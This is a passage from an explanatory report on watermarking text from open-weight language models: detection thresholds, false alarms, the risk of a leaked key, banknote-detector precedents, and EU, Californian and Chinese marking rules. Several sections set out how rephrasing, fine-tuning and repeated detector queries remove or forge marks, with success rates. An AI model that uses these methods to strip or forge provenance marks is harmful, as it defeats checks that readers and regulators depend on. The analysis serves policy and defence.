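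The tests of changed weights also assume that the holder has no other model of similar strength. A holder with such a model can use it to rewrite the marked model's text. Xue and colleagues found that one round of rewriting by a 9-billion-weight model reduced the detection rate of their mark from 92% to 32%, and three rounds reduced it to 17%. OpenStamp did much better, with detection rates of 91% on Llama-2-7B and 79% on Mistral-7B after one paraphrase. But the paraphrasing model had 14 billion weights, twice as many as the marked models, and its owner could have used it to write the original text.

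## Checking suspects and responding when the secret leaks

Even if a watermark survives every change to the weights, an inspector who tests for it gets only a score. Someone has to decide which scores should raise an alarm, who may run the test, and what to do if the secret leaks.

### One check from start to finish

Suppose a newspaper editor suspects that a reader's letter came from an open-weight model with an OpenStamp mark. Only the developer has the original output layer, so the editor sends the letter to the developer, which takes four steps:

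1. It splits the letter into tokens.
2. It runs the marked model and the original over the letter and records the probability that each gives to every token.
3. It adds up the log-likelihood ratio over all the tokens.
4. It compares the sum with a threshold, τ, and tells the editor whether the letter reached it.

The developer can do this without knowing the prompt, and *OpenStamp* reports its main results without using it. But running a model over every text takes much more computation than counting green tokens, which matters to a platform that wants to check millions of posts.

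A bank can check a suspect note on a second machine, but repeating this test on the same letter gives the same score. To check the result, the editor needs more writing from the same person or a different kind of evidence, such as earlier drafts.

### A threshold with a guarantee

For text from the unmarked original model, the developer can choose τ without any testing. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes text x, and q(x) the probability that the marked model does. The likelihood ratio is R = q(x)/p(x), and its average over texts from the original model is

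Σ p(x) · q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1.

R is never negative, so if it reached e^τ in more than a fraction e^(−τ) of these texts, those texts alone would push its average above 1. Therefore, the sum of log ratios, log R, reaches τ with probability at most e^(−τ). To limit false alarms to a rate α, the developer sets τ = log(1/α).

A stricter threshold requires longer texts. In the earlier committee example, a marked text gained about 0.07 units of evidence per token. At that rate, an average marked text would reach these thresholds at the following lengths:

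| Highest false-positive rate | Threshold τ | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 66 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 132 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 197 |

The rule is useful because such low rates are hard to confirm by experiment. Shekhar and colleagues found no false alarms in 500 texts, but that result was still compatible with a true rate of almost 0.8%. Showing in the same way that the rate was below one in a million would have required nearly four million texts without a false alarm.

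The guarantee does not cover human writing. If people write text x with probability h(x), the average of R becomes Σ h(x) · q(x)/p(x). Because h(x) and p(x) do not cancel, the average can be well above 1. In the committee example, the marked model is 1.6 times as likely as the original to write "proposal". A person who always prefers that word adds 0.47 units to the score each time, and ten such choices would push it past the threshold of 4.6 unless other words lowered it.

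Text from other companies' models has the same problem. The proof also assumes a fixed prompt and fixed sampling settings, which an inspector rarely knows. Under OpenStamp's rules, the original model stays private, so hardly anyone outside the company can submit text from it. The guarantee therefore covers very few of the texts an inspector will receive. For the rest, the developer has to set the threshold using samples of ordinary writing, or use a method such as GaussMark, whose false-positive rate holds for any text written independently of the key.

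### When most alarms are wrong

Suppose a platform checks a million texts, of which 10,000 come from the marked model. The detector finds 70% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The 70% is about the detection rate reported for OpenStamp on Llama-2-7B's answers after instruction training. The platform gets 7,000 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones, so 41% of its alarms are right.

A stricter threshold gives fewer but more reliable alarms. The detection rates in the second and third rows here are invented:

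| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 7,000 | 9,900 | 41% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 5,000 | 990 | 83% |
| 0.01% | 30% | 3,000 | 99 | 97% |

A platform that wants to estimate how much of its traffic comes from the model could use the first row, because it can subtract the expected false alarms from the total. A university that disciplines students needs something closer to the third row, and will miss most of the marked essays as a result.

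Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A teacher who checks 100 honest essays at a 1% false-positive rate has a 63% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. If ten developers mark their models and an inspector tests each text for all ten marks at the 1% rate, nearly 10% of unmarked texts could set off an alarm. To bring the total back to 1%, the inspector must run each test at a 0.1% rate, which raises τ by log 10, or 2.3.

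### What a positive result proves

Anyone who has the weights can produce marked text, so a correct detection points to the model but not to the person who used it. A company that runs a closed model may be able to search its records for the account that requested a text. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records, and it can't put a different number in each user's mark because, as Gloaguen and colleagues note, developers generally release a single fixed version. The mark may also survive fine-tuning and merging, so the text could come from a modified copy that the developer has never seen.

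The mark also doesn't show who did the thinking. Anthropic marks text from Claude, its closed model. Miessler explains in *Where an AI Watermark Can Hide in Plain Text* that a detected mark means only that Claude processed the text at some stage. Someone who pastes in a paragraph and asks for better grammar can get a marked paragraph back. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of press officers who draft a release themselves and use Claude only to translate or format it. The same would happen with an open-weight model, because it writes the corrected text one token at a time.

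A positive result is therefore better evidence of which model produced a large body of text than of what any one writer did. If thousands of fake product reviews carry one model's mark, investigators learn which model the sellers used, but they need payment records, accounts or computers to find the sellers.

### Forged marks on open-weight models

Gloaguen and colleagues do not consider forgery a fundamental issue for open-weight models, because a forger gains little by imitating a mark that anyone can produce by downloading the model for free. But this protects the developer's reputation only if people know that anyone can produce the mark. A court or newspaper that treated it as the developer's signature would blame the wrong party. If a developer used the same key for its open and closed models, anyone could also use the open weights to produce text that seemed to come from the closed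 service, a problem that separate keys prevent.

The argument also doesn't cover other victims. Someone could run a rival's article through the model, publish the marked version under the rival's name and accuse the rival of using AI. The accusation would be false even though the mark was valid. Forgery would matter more if people started to rely on marks as proof of origin. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) suggests that recipients could use a public detector to verify messages from AI agents that write on people's behalf. A mark from an open-weight model would be poor proof of origin, because an impostor could run the same model.

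### Who may run the detector

A developer can keep the check to itself, share it with approved inspectors or open it to everyone:

| Who may check | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer alone | An adversary can't practise on the detector | Outsiders have to trust the issuer, and few texts get checked |
| Approved inspectors | The people most likely to need a check can get one | Someone has to choose them, and one of them may leak results or access |
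| Everyone | Readers can check what they see | Adversaries can check too |

Anthropic has chosen the middle option for Claude's text watermark. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, organisations eligible to check for the marks include regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools. Selected business customers can also check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

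Google's SynthID watermark is a hidden signal in images, video and audio. At first, Google limited its detector to active journalists and verification professionals, who had to apply from a work email address (*SynthID Detector onboarding form*). In October 2026 it opened the detector to everyone. The detector recognises media made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, a South Korean internet company, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*. Support for Apple is due soon.

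Members of the public must sign in to Google's SynthID Detector with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, asked Google about alternatives and was told there were none. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the site sets daily limits and bans bulk checking by software. It deletes uploads after the check but keeps a short fingerprint of each file for 24 hours.

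The detector shows either "watermark detected" or "watermark not detected", and for video and audio it also shows which segments carry the mark. The wording of Google's sample result, that the media "was made or edited with Google AI", also covers media that AI only partly made. According to the site, a negative result does not rule out AI, and the detector very rarely flags media that nobody watermarked.

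Even rare false alarms add up when a detector runs many checks. Google's checks in Search, Chrome and its Gemini app handle more than a million requests a day. In a 2025 paper, Google's researchers tested a variant of the image mark at a 0.1% false-positive rate and detected 99.72% of marked images even after the most damaging edits they tried. At that rate, a million checks of unmarked images would produce 1,000 false alarms.

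The public site does not check text, although *SynthID Detector*, Google's announcement of the first version, listed text as something users could upload. The site also shows what is possible when a few large companies add marks on their own servers, which is a much easier setting than open weights.

### What repeated queries reveal

An adversary who rechecks a text after each change learns more from a more detailed detector answer. With a yes or no, the adversary learns when to stop, and a score for each token also shows which words carry the mark. Milis and colleagues found that a p-value for the whole text is almost as revealing as token scores, because the adversary can get a good estimate of a word's score by comparing the p-values with and without that word.

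They measured the difference on 1,000 marked answers of about 360 tokens each. For forgery, they tried to add the mark to 1,000 answers that people had written. The threshold allowed one false positive in 1,000. These are the adversary's success rates against a widely used generation-time watermark called Gumbel-max, in which the key determines the "random" choice of each token:

| Attack | No detector | Yes or no | Score for each token |
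|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by rephrasing the whole text | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Removal by changing 10% of the words | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Forgery by rephrasing the whole text | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Forgery by changing 10% of the words | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

Rephrasing removes most marks without any detector, so a detection service that answers only yes or no adds only a little to the risk of removal. It also barely helps forgers. Token scores make both removal and forgery much easier, and with a green-list watermark they raised the success rate of forgery by rephrasing to 79%. A public service should therefore return only a verdict. Milis and colleagues suggest limiting the number of queries, since an adversary needs one for each attempt.

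These limits work less well against someone who holds the weights, because that person only needs to find out whether a retrained model still produces the mark, not check every text. If a yes-or-no detector flags none of 100 texts from the new model, it probably detects fewer than 3% of that model's texts. A hundred queries would therefore be enough, and the holder could spread them over a few days or several accounts, then publish the cleaned weights.

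Disclosing exact scores would be especially dangerous for OpenStamp. The holder of the marked model can already calculate that model's part of the likelihood ratio, so each exact score would reveal something about the original model, which the developer is trying to keep private.

### Detectors that everyone can use

Milis and colleagues propose publishing half of the mark. The sampling code randomly chooses one of two keys for each token. The developer releases a detector for the first key and keeps the second secret. Central banks similarly let shops check Level 2 features and keep Level 3 features for themselves.

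The secret half can also expose tampering. Let S_pub and S_priv be a text's scores under the public and private keys. In an untouched text neither key has an advantage, so the difference

T = S_pub − S_priv

should be close to zero. Someone who uses the public detector to remove the mark lowers S_pub more than S_priv and makes T negative. A forger raises S_pub alone and makes T positive. To judge whether T is too large to be chance, the developer flips the sign of each token's contribution at random, many times over, and counts how often the total comes out as extreme as the real one.

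This test caught most of the adversaries who pushed the public score as far as they could. More careful ones stopped before the imbalance became obvious. When they had token scores and were allowed to change 20% of the words, their forgeries passed both tests in up to 45% of cases. When they rephrased text to remove the mark, they succeeded up to 99% of the time, compared with 81% for rephrasing without a detector. When the public detector gave only a verdict, careful adversaries did about as well as those with no detector.

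Splitting the key would probably not reveal that someone had retrained a model's weights. Milis and colleagues found that changes made without targeting either key weaken both halves equally, which leaves T near zero.

Cryptographers have tried to make watermarks that can be detected without a secret. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to hide a digital signature in generated text. The model generates candidate wordings, and the software keeps those that encode the next part of the signature. Only the holder of the private key can create the signature, but anyone can verify it with the public key, so the detector contains no secret that could leak.

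This kind of detection is fragile. Milis and colleagues point out that it needs an unbroken stretch of the text to survive, and that predictable text leaves too little freedom to encode a signature. They conclude that no cryptographic method is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. *DHMark* (2026) describes the same tension between authenticity and robustness, and uses a public registry so that the detector doesn't have to recover an exact signature from the text. Signatures also don't suit open weights, because someone running the model at home can leave out the software that encodes them, and giving that person the private key would let them sign anything.

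People may be able to use a published detector to remove a watermark even if they can't use it to forge one. *An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) uses one neural network to add the mark and another to detect it, so that outsiders with the detector still find it hard to work out how to add marks. But one of the removal attacks it discusses assumes the attacker has no detector, because repeated trials with one would make removal easy.

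The issuer might also lie about a result. *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) addresses this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The issuer runs its private detector and publishes a proof that it did so correctly. A student accused of using AI could have the proof checked without anyone learning the key. This makes issuer-only checking easier to trust, but the proof shows only that the calculation was correct, so a false positive would also come with a valid proof.

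### Replacing a secret after a leak

When the secret of a banknote feature leaks, the central bank can change the notes it prints next without the public noticing. Giesecke+Devrient says customers can add new functions to the M-Feature partway through a series, and that it offers functions for telling one series from another.

The old notes remain a weakness for a while, because sorting machines have to keep accepting genuine notes without the new function, and a forger who knows the old secret can imitate those. The central bank can shorten this period by destroying old notes as they come in and issuing new ones. Notes return every 15 months on average, so much of the everyday stock would be replaced within a few years, though hoarded notes would take longer.

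If the leak is serious enough, the central bank can issue a new series and withdraw the old one. Once shops stop accepting the old notes, people have a reason to exchange them, and a forger has to take any remaining forgeries to a bank. Replacing a series is slow and expensive. According to the European Central Bank, the first euro notes appeared in 2002 and the second series began to appear in 2013. It is now preparing a third but has not set a launch date.

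The developer of an open-weight model has no equivalent. Its options depend on what leaked:

| What leaks | What an adversary can do | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The key of a green-list watermark | Edit texts precisely to remove the mark, or forge it | Treat later positive results as weak evidence, and use a new key for the next model |
| OpenStamp's original output layer | Restore the unmarked model and share it | Nothing for that model |
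| The public half of a split key | Change the public score at will | Rely on the private half |

A new key protects only models the developer has not yet released. People can keep the old weights, which work as well after the leak as before. Those who want unmarked text will switch to the new model only if it is better enough to make up for the mark. The developer should still keep testing for the old mark, because many users will never hear of the leak or bother to exploit it. Test results from before the leak also remain useful if the developer can prove when it ran the tests.

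Most of the useful precautions come before release. Using a separate key for each model limits a leak to that model, but inspectors then have to test more keys and use stricter thresholds. A developer could also embed a second mark and leave its detector unused until the first mark fails, much as a central bank keeps features in reserve. Adding the second mark would weaken both marks or make the text worse, and it would not help if the original weights leaked.

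The choice of detector affects what a thief can steal. A green-list detector needs only the key, so the developer can store the original weights offline. OpenStamp's detector has to run the original model for every check, so a developer that offers detection as a service has to keep the original weights, the secret that would do the most damage if stolen, on a computer that answers requests from outside.

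## Making the mark compulsory in products that others control

A legislature that wants watermarks in open-weight models has to regulate software that runs on other people's computers. Central banks had the same problem when scanners and colour printers became cheap enough for home counterfeiters. They designed the notes but didn't make the machines and programs that people used to copy them.

### Secret detectors in copiers and graphics software

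Since about 1996, many banknotes have carried a pattern of five small circles that stops some colour photocopiers from copying them. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, discovered it on a €10 note in early 2002 while experimenting with a Xerox copier. He named it the EURion constellation, after the currency code EUR and the constellation Orion. Designers hide the circles in the artwork. On one former £20 note they are the heads of musical notes, and on some dollar notes they are the zeros in small yellow numbers.

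The pattern's inventors and users keep its technical details secret, but Kuhn needed only a banknote and a copier to find it. A copier that blocks banknotes lets anyone test for the pattern by trying different images and seeing which ones it won't copy.

Graphics programs use a different detector. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, an association of central banks, offered it free to computer and software manufacturers, who could decide whether to install it. Adobe put it into Photoshop, and Jasc into Paint Shop Pro. Both companies reportedly received a finished module without an explanation of how it worked. Like the MM box in German cash machines, it was a secret sensor inside somebody else's product, but this one was software that anyone could buy and experiment with.

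Outsiders soon learned roughly what the module did. Steven Murdoch, also at Cambridge, and others found that it detects a digital watermark in the image rather than the five circles. In *Mandatory Banknote Detection Code*, a 2004 discussion started by metamatic on the technology site Slashdot, one commenter described about twelve hours of experiments in which he pasted images from an unprotected program into a trial version of Paint Shop Pro. He also concluded that the circles played no part, but guessed that the module compared each image with a stored fingerprint. Some distortions occasionally disrupted detection, but he found no way to create a new image that the module wrongly identified as money.

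Twelve hours is a light test, but the module's secret was still better kept than that of the circles, and the experiments revealed little that would help a counterfeiter. Counterfeiters didn't have to defeat the module anyway, because they could use other programs, which didn't contain it.

### The 2004 plan to make detection compulsory

In June 2004 the British newspaper *The Observer* reported that the European Union would close this gap with legislation, to be drafted by the end of the year, that would force computer and software manufacturers to install banknote detection. The report said that home counterfeiting was booming and that many of the notes were good enough for vending machines. A criminal could buy a £2 train ticket with a fake £20 note and collect £18 in genuine change.

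The journalist Declan McCullagh reprinted the article for his mailing list and objected, in *Eurocrats order software to include do-not-copy-currency feature* (2004), that the plan assumed users cannot modify their own software and that whoever supplies it is subject to European law. Neither is generally true of open-source software, whose source code anyone may read and change. For example, he expected the developers of GIMP, a free image editor, to write the detector as an optional component that users could leave out when they built the program. The developers also seemed to be students in Berkeley, California, who might not care about European law.

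Slashdot's readers also pointed out that a counterfeiter could keep using an old version of a program that lacked the detector. They added that removing the detector might be a crime, but a counterfeiter is already committing a more serious one, and nobody could prove the removal if the modified program never left the counterfeiter's computer. The same problems apply to open-weight models, where the old versions are the unmarked models people have already downloaded.

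Other readers defended the plan as a way to stop people from printing a few notes at home, which would leave the police more time for professional counterfeiters. The commenter who had tested the module agreed with the aim but preferred to put detectors in scanners and printers, because few companies make those devices, whereas anyone can write an image editor. Another reader replied that printers are hard to update and have little computing power to spare.

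The plan appears not to have become law. The European Central Bank's November 2025 opinion on the EU's anti-counterfeiting programme describes these detectors as a technology that the central banks' group supports and uses, and mentions no legal duty to install them. The group evidently still considers the technology worthwhile, since in 2022 it extended its agreement with Digimarc, the American company that developed the watermark, until the end of 2029.

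Voluntary adoption may have been enough for central banks because a few companies sold most of the popular products. Central banks could also tolerate some products without the feature, since a note edited in GIMP and printed at home still has the wrong paper and no hologram. If an AI program doesn't watermark its text, readers have no other test to identify the text as AI-written.

### Printers that mark their own pages

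Many colour laser printers add a faint grid of yellow dots to every page. The dots are too small and pale to notice in ordinary light. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, compared test pages from one range of Xerox printers and found that the grid encoded the date, the time and the printer's serial number. The US Secret Service had arranged for manufacturers to include such information to help trace counterfeits.

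These printers are a closer precedent for marked weights than the banknote detectors, because the user owns a machine that marks whatever it produces. The arrangement worked for years without public debate, partly because hardly anyone knew about it. Few owners could have changed their printer's software, whereas people who download open weights usually do so to change or inspect them, and they have free tools for it.

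The dots have lost some of their value as evidence since then. In 2018, researchers at Dresden's technical university published software that reads several manufacturers' patterns and can mask them by printing extra dots. An investigator who finds a clear pattern still has a good lead, because each printer has its own serial number. A mark in an open-weight model would identify only the model, because every downloaded copy is the same.

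### Europe's marking duty

The EU has passed a marking law for AI but not for graphics software. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires text, images, audio and video produced by generative AI systems to be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking account of cost, the type of content and the state of the art.

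The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, set a deadline of 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

Another law firm's guide, Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, explains that the duties in Article 50 apply to AI systems rather than models. A chatbot is a system and the weights inside it are a model, so the distinction matters a great deal for open weights. The duty in Article 50(2) falls on the system's "provider", broadly the company that puts it on the market under its own name.

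Suppose a company in Lyon downloads an open-weight model, trains it on letters to customers and sells access to it as a writing assistant. The company is now the provider of a system and has to mark what the assistant writes. It can do this with a generation-time watermark, since it controls the server and wants to obey the law. A mark in the weights would save it some work, but it can comply without one.

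A fraudster who runs the same weights at home won't add a watermark, so only a mark already in the weights would make a difference. But the developer who published the weights has supplied a model, not a system, so Article 50(2) does not clearly require the developer to include a mark.

### How the duty for open weights became optional

The EU considered such an obligation. Companies can show that they comply with Article 50(2) by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with help from the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission says about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026. A company that doesn't sign must show the authorities that its own measures are adequate.

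*First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, December 2025) had a separate measure for open weights. Under this measure, signatories that release open-weight models "will implement structural marking techniques encoded in the weights during model training". This was meant to help companies that build products on the model, such as the one in Lyon.

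In the glossary, the drafters called the security of structural marking in a downloadable model "inherently limited" because the watermarking key must be shipped with the model, at least implicitly. This is only partly right. Marked weights must contain the pattern to produce marked text, but with OpenStamp, for example, the holder can't separate it from the rest of the layer. The better reason to doubt its security is that the holder can weaken the mark by fine-tuning the model, without needing the key.

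The obligation disappeared in the second draft, in March 2026. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026), in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, explain that they made measures voluntary where these went beyond what the AI Act requires. Model developers were now only "encouraged" to put marks in their models. The final code, which appeared on 10 June 2026, kept this approach:

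| Subject | First draft, December 2025 | Final code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Signatories must encode a mark in the weights during training | No separate measure |
| Other models | Developers must mark output at the level of the model | Developers are encouraged to do so |
| Forbidding removal | The terms or documentation must forbid users to remove any mark | The terms or documentation must forbid users to remove metadata; for open-source releases, a notice about good practice is enough |
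| Public detector | Free, with confidence scores | Free, but signatories may restrict text detectors to verified experts |
| Logs or fingerprints of output | Required where the marks are not good enough | Optional |

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside its content, such as the date on a photograph. Plain text has nowhere to store metadata, so the code relies on a watermark for text. Signatories need to watermark free-form text only if it is longer than 200 tokens.

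The final version of the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) encourages model developers to "implement watermarking at the model level". The same passage defines "model watermarking" as a generation-time watermark, so a developer could apparently follow the recommendation without marking the weights, by supplying sampling code that adds the watermark. A fraudster running the model at home could avoid the watermark by not using that code.

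The code makes one explicit exception because secrets don't last on other people's machines. Signatories must attach a digital signature to metadata and protect the private key that creates it, but they don't have to protect the key where the setting makes this impossible, such as when a system runs locally on the user's own computer.

Lawyers and campaigners disagree about whether the change was necessary. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, considers the final wording consistent with Article 50, which imposes duties only on systems. WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video and technology, argued during the consultation that a duty for open-weight models was within the law's scope. Its *Input to the Second Draft of the Code of Practice* (2026) warned that people who use open weights privately would have no obligation at any point, and that disinformation campaigns would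 face "zero friction".

The gap that WITNESS describes is real, but a voluntary code that explains an existing duty is a weak way to create a new one. If the EU wants marks in open weights, amending the Act would be safer. The code could change sooner, because the AI Office will review it at least every two years.

### What the code requires signatories to test

Signatories have to test their marks before a system goes on the market and regularly afterwards. The tests must include common alterations such as compression, cropping, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and printing and scanning. Signatories must also assess deliberate attacks, such as copying or removing a mark.

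These are all changes to the content. The code doesn't list fine-tuning, merging or any other change to a model's weights. That omission makes sense for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but a developer of an open-weight model could pass every listed test with a mark that fades when someone trains the model on a few million tokens of ordinary text.

The code also sets no minimum detection rate and no maximum false-positive rate. Until the authorities recognise common benchmarks, signatories test against their own benchmarks and industry practice. Two companies could therefore both report a "robust" watermark after very different tests. As a safeguard, however, signatories must measure errors on varied samples, including material that their own system did not produce. This would reveal a detector that appears to work only because its developer tested it on a narrow set of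 human writing.

The phrase "as far as this is technically feasible" could excuse a weak mark in open weights. A developer could show that no known method survives full fine-tuning and argue that its own fragile mark is therefore the best available. The phrase can also make the duty stricter as watermarks improve, without any change to the law.

### Public detectors and secret checks

A central bank can keep its best features secret because shops and the public have other features to check. Under the EU code, a signatory whose output may reach the public must give the public a detector, normally free of charge. Regulators, police, the media, researchers, schools and civil society organisations must have free access with no limit on the number of requests.

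This conflicts with an issuer-held check, though less than it seems to. The signatory can publish a specification, release a program or run an online service, and an online service gives the public an answer without revealing the key. The code also recommends limiting the rate of requests, which makes it harder to practise fooling the detector.

A signatory may restrict the detector for free-form text to verified experts, because text watermarks are less reliable and the results might mislead people. This exception lasts only until better methods become the state of the art, so a developer that invents a very reliable text watermark would lose its main reason for keeping the detector from the public. Central banks, by contrast, keep their most trusted features secret.

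Three other rules would cause trouble for a mark like OpenStamp, whose detector needs the developer's unmarked original layer:

- **Companies that build on the model.** The company in Lyon has to offer a detector for its output. It may use the model developer's detector, but remains responsible for compliance. If the developer stops running the service, the company can't replace it and has to add a mark of its own.
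- **Closure.** A signatory that stops offering its own detector without a replacement must hand it to the authorities, under confidentiality safeguards. With OpenStamp this includes the original layer, so a regulator would have to guard the secret that removes the mark completely.
- **Privacy.** A detection service must delete submitted content immediately after the check and may keep only minimal records, such as traffic logs, for security. This protects people who submit confidential texts. It also makes it harder to notice that someone has submitted fifty slightly different versions of the same essay.

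A developer could perhaps keep a second mark secret. The code requires a detector for every marking technique that a signatory uses to meet its marking commitment. This rule does not seem to cover an additional mark that the developer does not rely on for compliance. The public could then check the official mark while the developer kept the other in reserve, though any second mark lowers text quality.

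The code also requires signatories to make their watermark detectors interoperable by 2 February 2027, so that people don't have to try each company's detector in turn. One option is a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use. Someone who wants to get rid of the watermark would then have the signpost to remove as well.

### California's licences and China's labels

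California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and amended in 2025, comes closer to regulating what happens after a model leaves its developer. It applies to developers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. Developers must include in this content a latent disclosure, a hidden record of the developer's name, the system and the time of creation. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Developers must also offer the public a free detection tool.

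A developer that licenses its system to another company must require by contract that the licensee keep the system's ability to add the disclosure. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system.

Losing the right to use a model is a serious threat under a conventional licence, because the developer knows who the customer is and can cut off access or sue. If someone who downloaded open weights anonymously loses that right, the files keep working and the developer probably never learns about the change.

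The 2025 amendment therefore also covers websites that offer models for download. From January 2027, they may not knowingly offer generative AI systems that don't place the required disclosures. This resembles the suggestion to put banknote detectors in printers and scanners, because a few large websites distribute most open models. But the rule applies only when a website knows that a system doesn't comply, and a system can comply by adding disclosures in software that a determined user can leave out.

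China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, combine visible labels with hidden ones in a file's metadata. They encourage digital watermarks but don't generally require them. Online platforms have to look for the hidden labels and warn users about content that carries them or otherwise appears to be AI-generated. The rules also forbid anyone, including the holder, to maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal a label, or to provide others with tools for doing so.

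A ban on malicious removal can help against a company that openly sells a watermark remover. It is harder to apply to a person who fine-tunes a model on medical texts and weakens its mark as a side effect.

None of these three sets of rules requires developers to mark weights in a way that holders cannot undo. California's wording on removal is the strictest, but it applies to disclosures in finished content other than text, and only to the extent technically feasible.

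### Who could carry the duty

WITNESS proposed dividing the work. Developers would mark models during training, people who fine-tune a model would preserve the mark where feasible, and hosting platforms would make sure that the models they distribute keep a mark or receive a new one. A legislature could also put duties on companies that offer services to the public, and on private holders:

| Who has the duty | What the law could require | What would remain out of reach |
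|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Embed a mark, test it and keep the unmarked weights private | Changes after the release, earlier unmarked models and developers abroad |
| Company that publishes a modified version | Check the mark after training and repair or replace it | Modified versions that people share privately |
| Website that hosts models | Refuse models without a working mark | Direct file sharing and websites in other countries |
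| Company that offers a service | Mark all output on its own server | Text from other people's copies |
| Private holder | Leave the mark in place | Almost everything, since nobody sees what happens on a private computer |

A secret check makes it harder to share the duty. A company that fine-tunes a model can't detect the mark itself, so to preserve it, the company would have to generate a few hundred texts with the new version and send them to the original developer, which would report how many still carried the mark. If too few did, the company could not repair the mark without the developer's secrets. It would have to embed its own mark and run its own detector, so the number of marks an inspector has to test for would grow with every popular modification.

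Hosting websites have the same problem on a larger scale. Gloaguen and colleagues counted almost 200,000 models on Hugging Face. Generating 100 texts of 200 tokens with each would take about 4 billion tokens, which a large platform could manage. It would be harder to arrange access to every developer's detector and to decide what to do with older models that never had a mark. A platform that refused all of those would lose a large part of its collection.

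Central banks approached the makers of graphics software, scanners and printers because these companies could install a closed module once and ship it to millions of customers without learning its secret. The developer of an open-weight model is in a similar position before release, and can add a watermark more easily than anyone who handles the model later.

Liability would still be unclear. Slaughter and May asks who should be liable when someone removes a robust mark and spreads the resulting deepfake on a social network: the developer, the platform or only the person who did it. With open weights, there may also be several modified versions of the model between the developer and that person. A developer who was liable for all of them would have little reason to publish weights.

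### For and against a compulsory mark in the weights

Supporters of a duty can point out that a block in ordinary software can discourage home counterfeiters even if professionals get around it. Many users of open-weight models likewise run what they download unchanged. If the weights contained a mark, these users' texts would carry it by default, whereas a law that covers only finished systems leaves their texts unmarked.

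A duty would also help honest companies. The company in Lyon could use the model developer's mark and detector instead of choosing its own, though it might need to repair the mark after fine-tuning. Developers would have a reason to invest in better marks. They lack one now because a mark makes a model slightly worse and rival models are unmarked. Even a fragile mark would help researchers estimate how much of a website's text comes from a particular model.

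The main objection is that a compulsory mark would least affect the people who most want to avoid detection. They can fine-tune the mark away, use a copy that someone else has cleaned, or choose a model that never had a mark. How much this matters depends on how many of the harmful texts come from these people. Suppose 900 people use a marked model unmodified and each post 10 fake reviews, while 100 people use a cleaned copy and each post 1,000. Although 90% of users have a marked model, the mark appears in only 9,000 of the 109,000 reviews, or about 8%. If every user posted the same number of reviews, it would appear in 90%. Nobody has good data on which case is closer to reality, and the answer is probably different for students' essays than for organised fraud.

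A compulsory mark would also burden people who do nothing wrong. The developer would have to keep its unmarked weights private, which takes away something that researchers value in open models. It would also have to run a detector for years after it stopped earning money from the model. The EU code lets signatories with fewer than a million monthly users charge for heavy use of an expensive detector, but a developer of open weights doesn't know how many people use its model. These burdens might lead a university laboratory to decide not to publish its model.

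Older models weaken the case further, because they are unmarked and would compete with marked models from the start. The effect of a marking requirement would grow only as new models became clearly better than the old ones, and only if developers in other countries faced the same requirement.

On balance, a modest duty is easier to defend than a strict one. A legislature could require developers of the most capable open-weight models to embed a mark, test it against a published list of changes to the weights, and report the detection rates and the loss of quality. The EU's list of alterations to content shows what this list might look like, and regulators could add to the list as methods improved. Developers would know in advance how to comply, and courts could use the reports to judge how little a missing mark proves.

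A strict duty would hold developers responsible if anyone removed the mark. No known method prevents removal by people who can fine-tune the model, so the only safe way to comply would be to stop releasing weights. The serious arguments for and against restricting open-weight models mostly concern matters such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A legislature that wants such a restriction should debate it on those grounds and not introduce it through a rule about watermarks.
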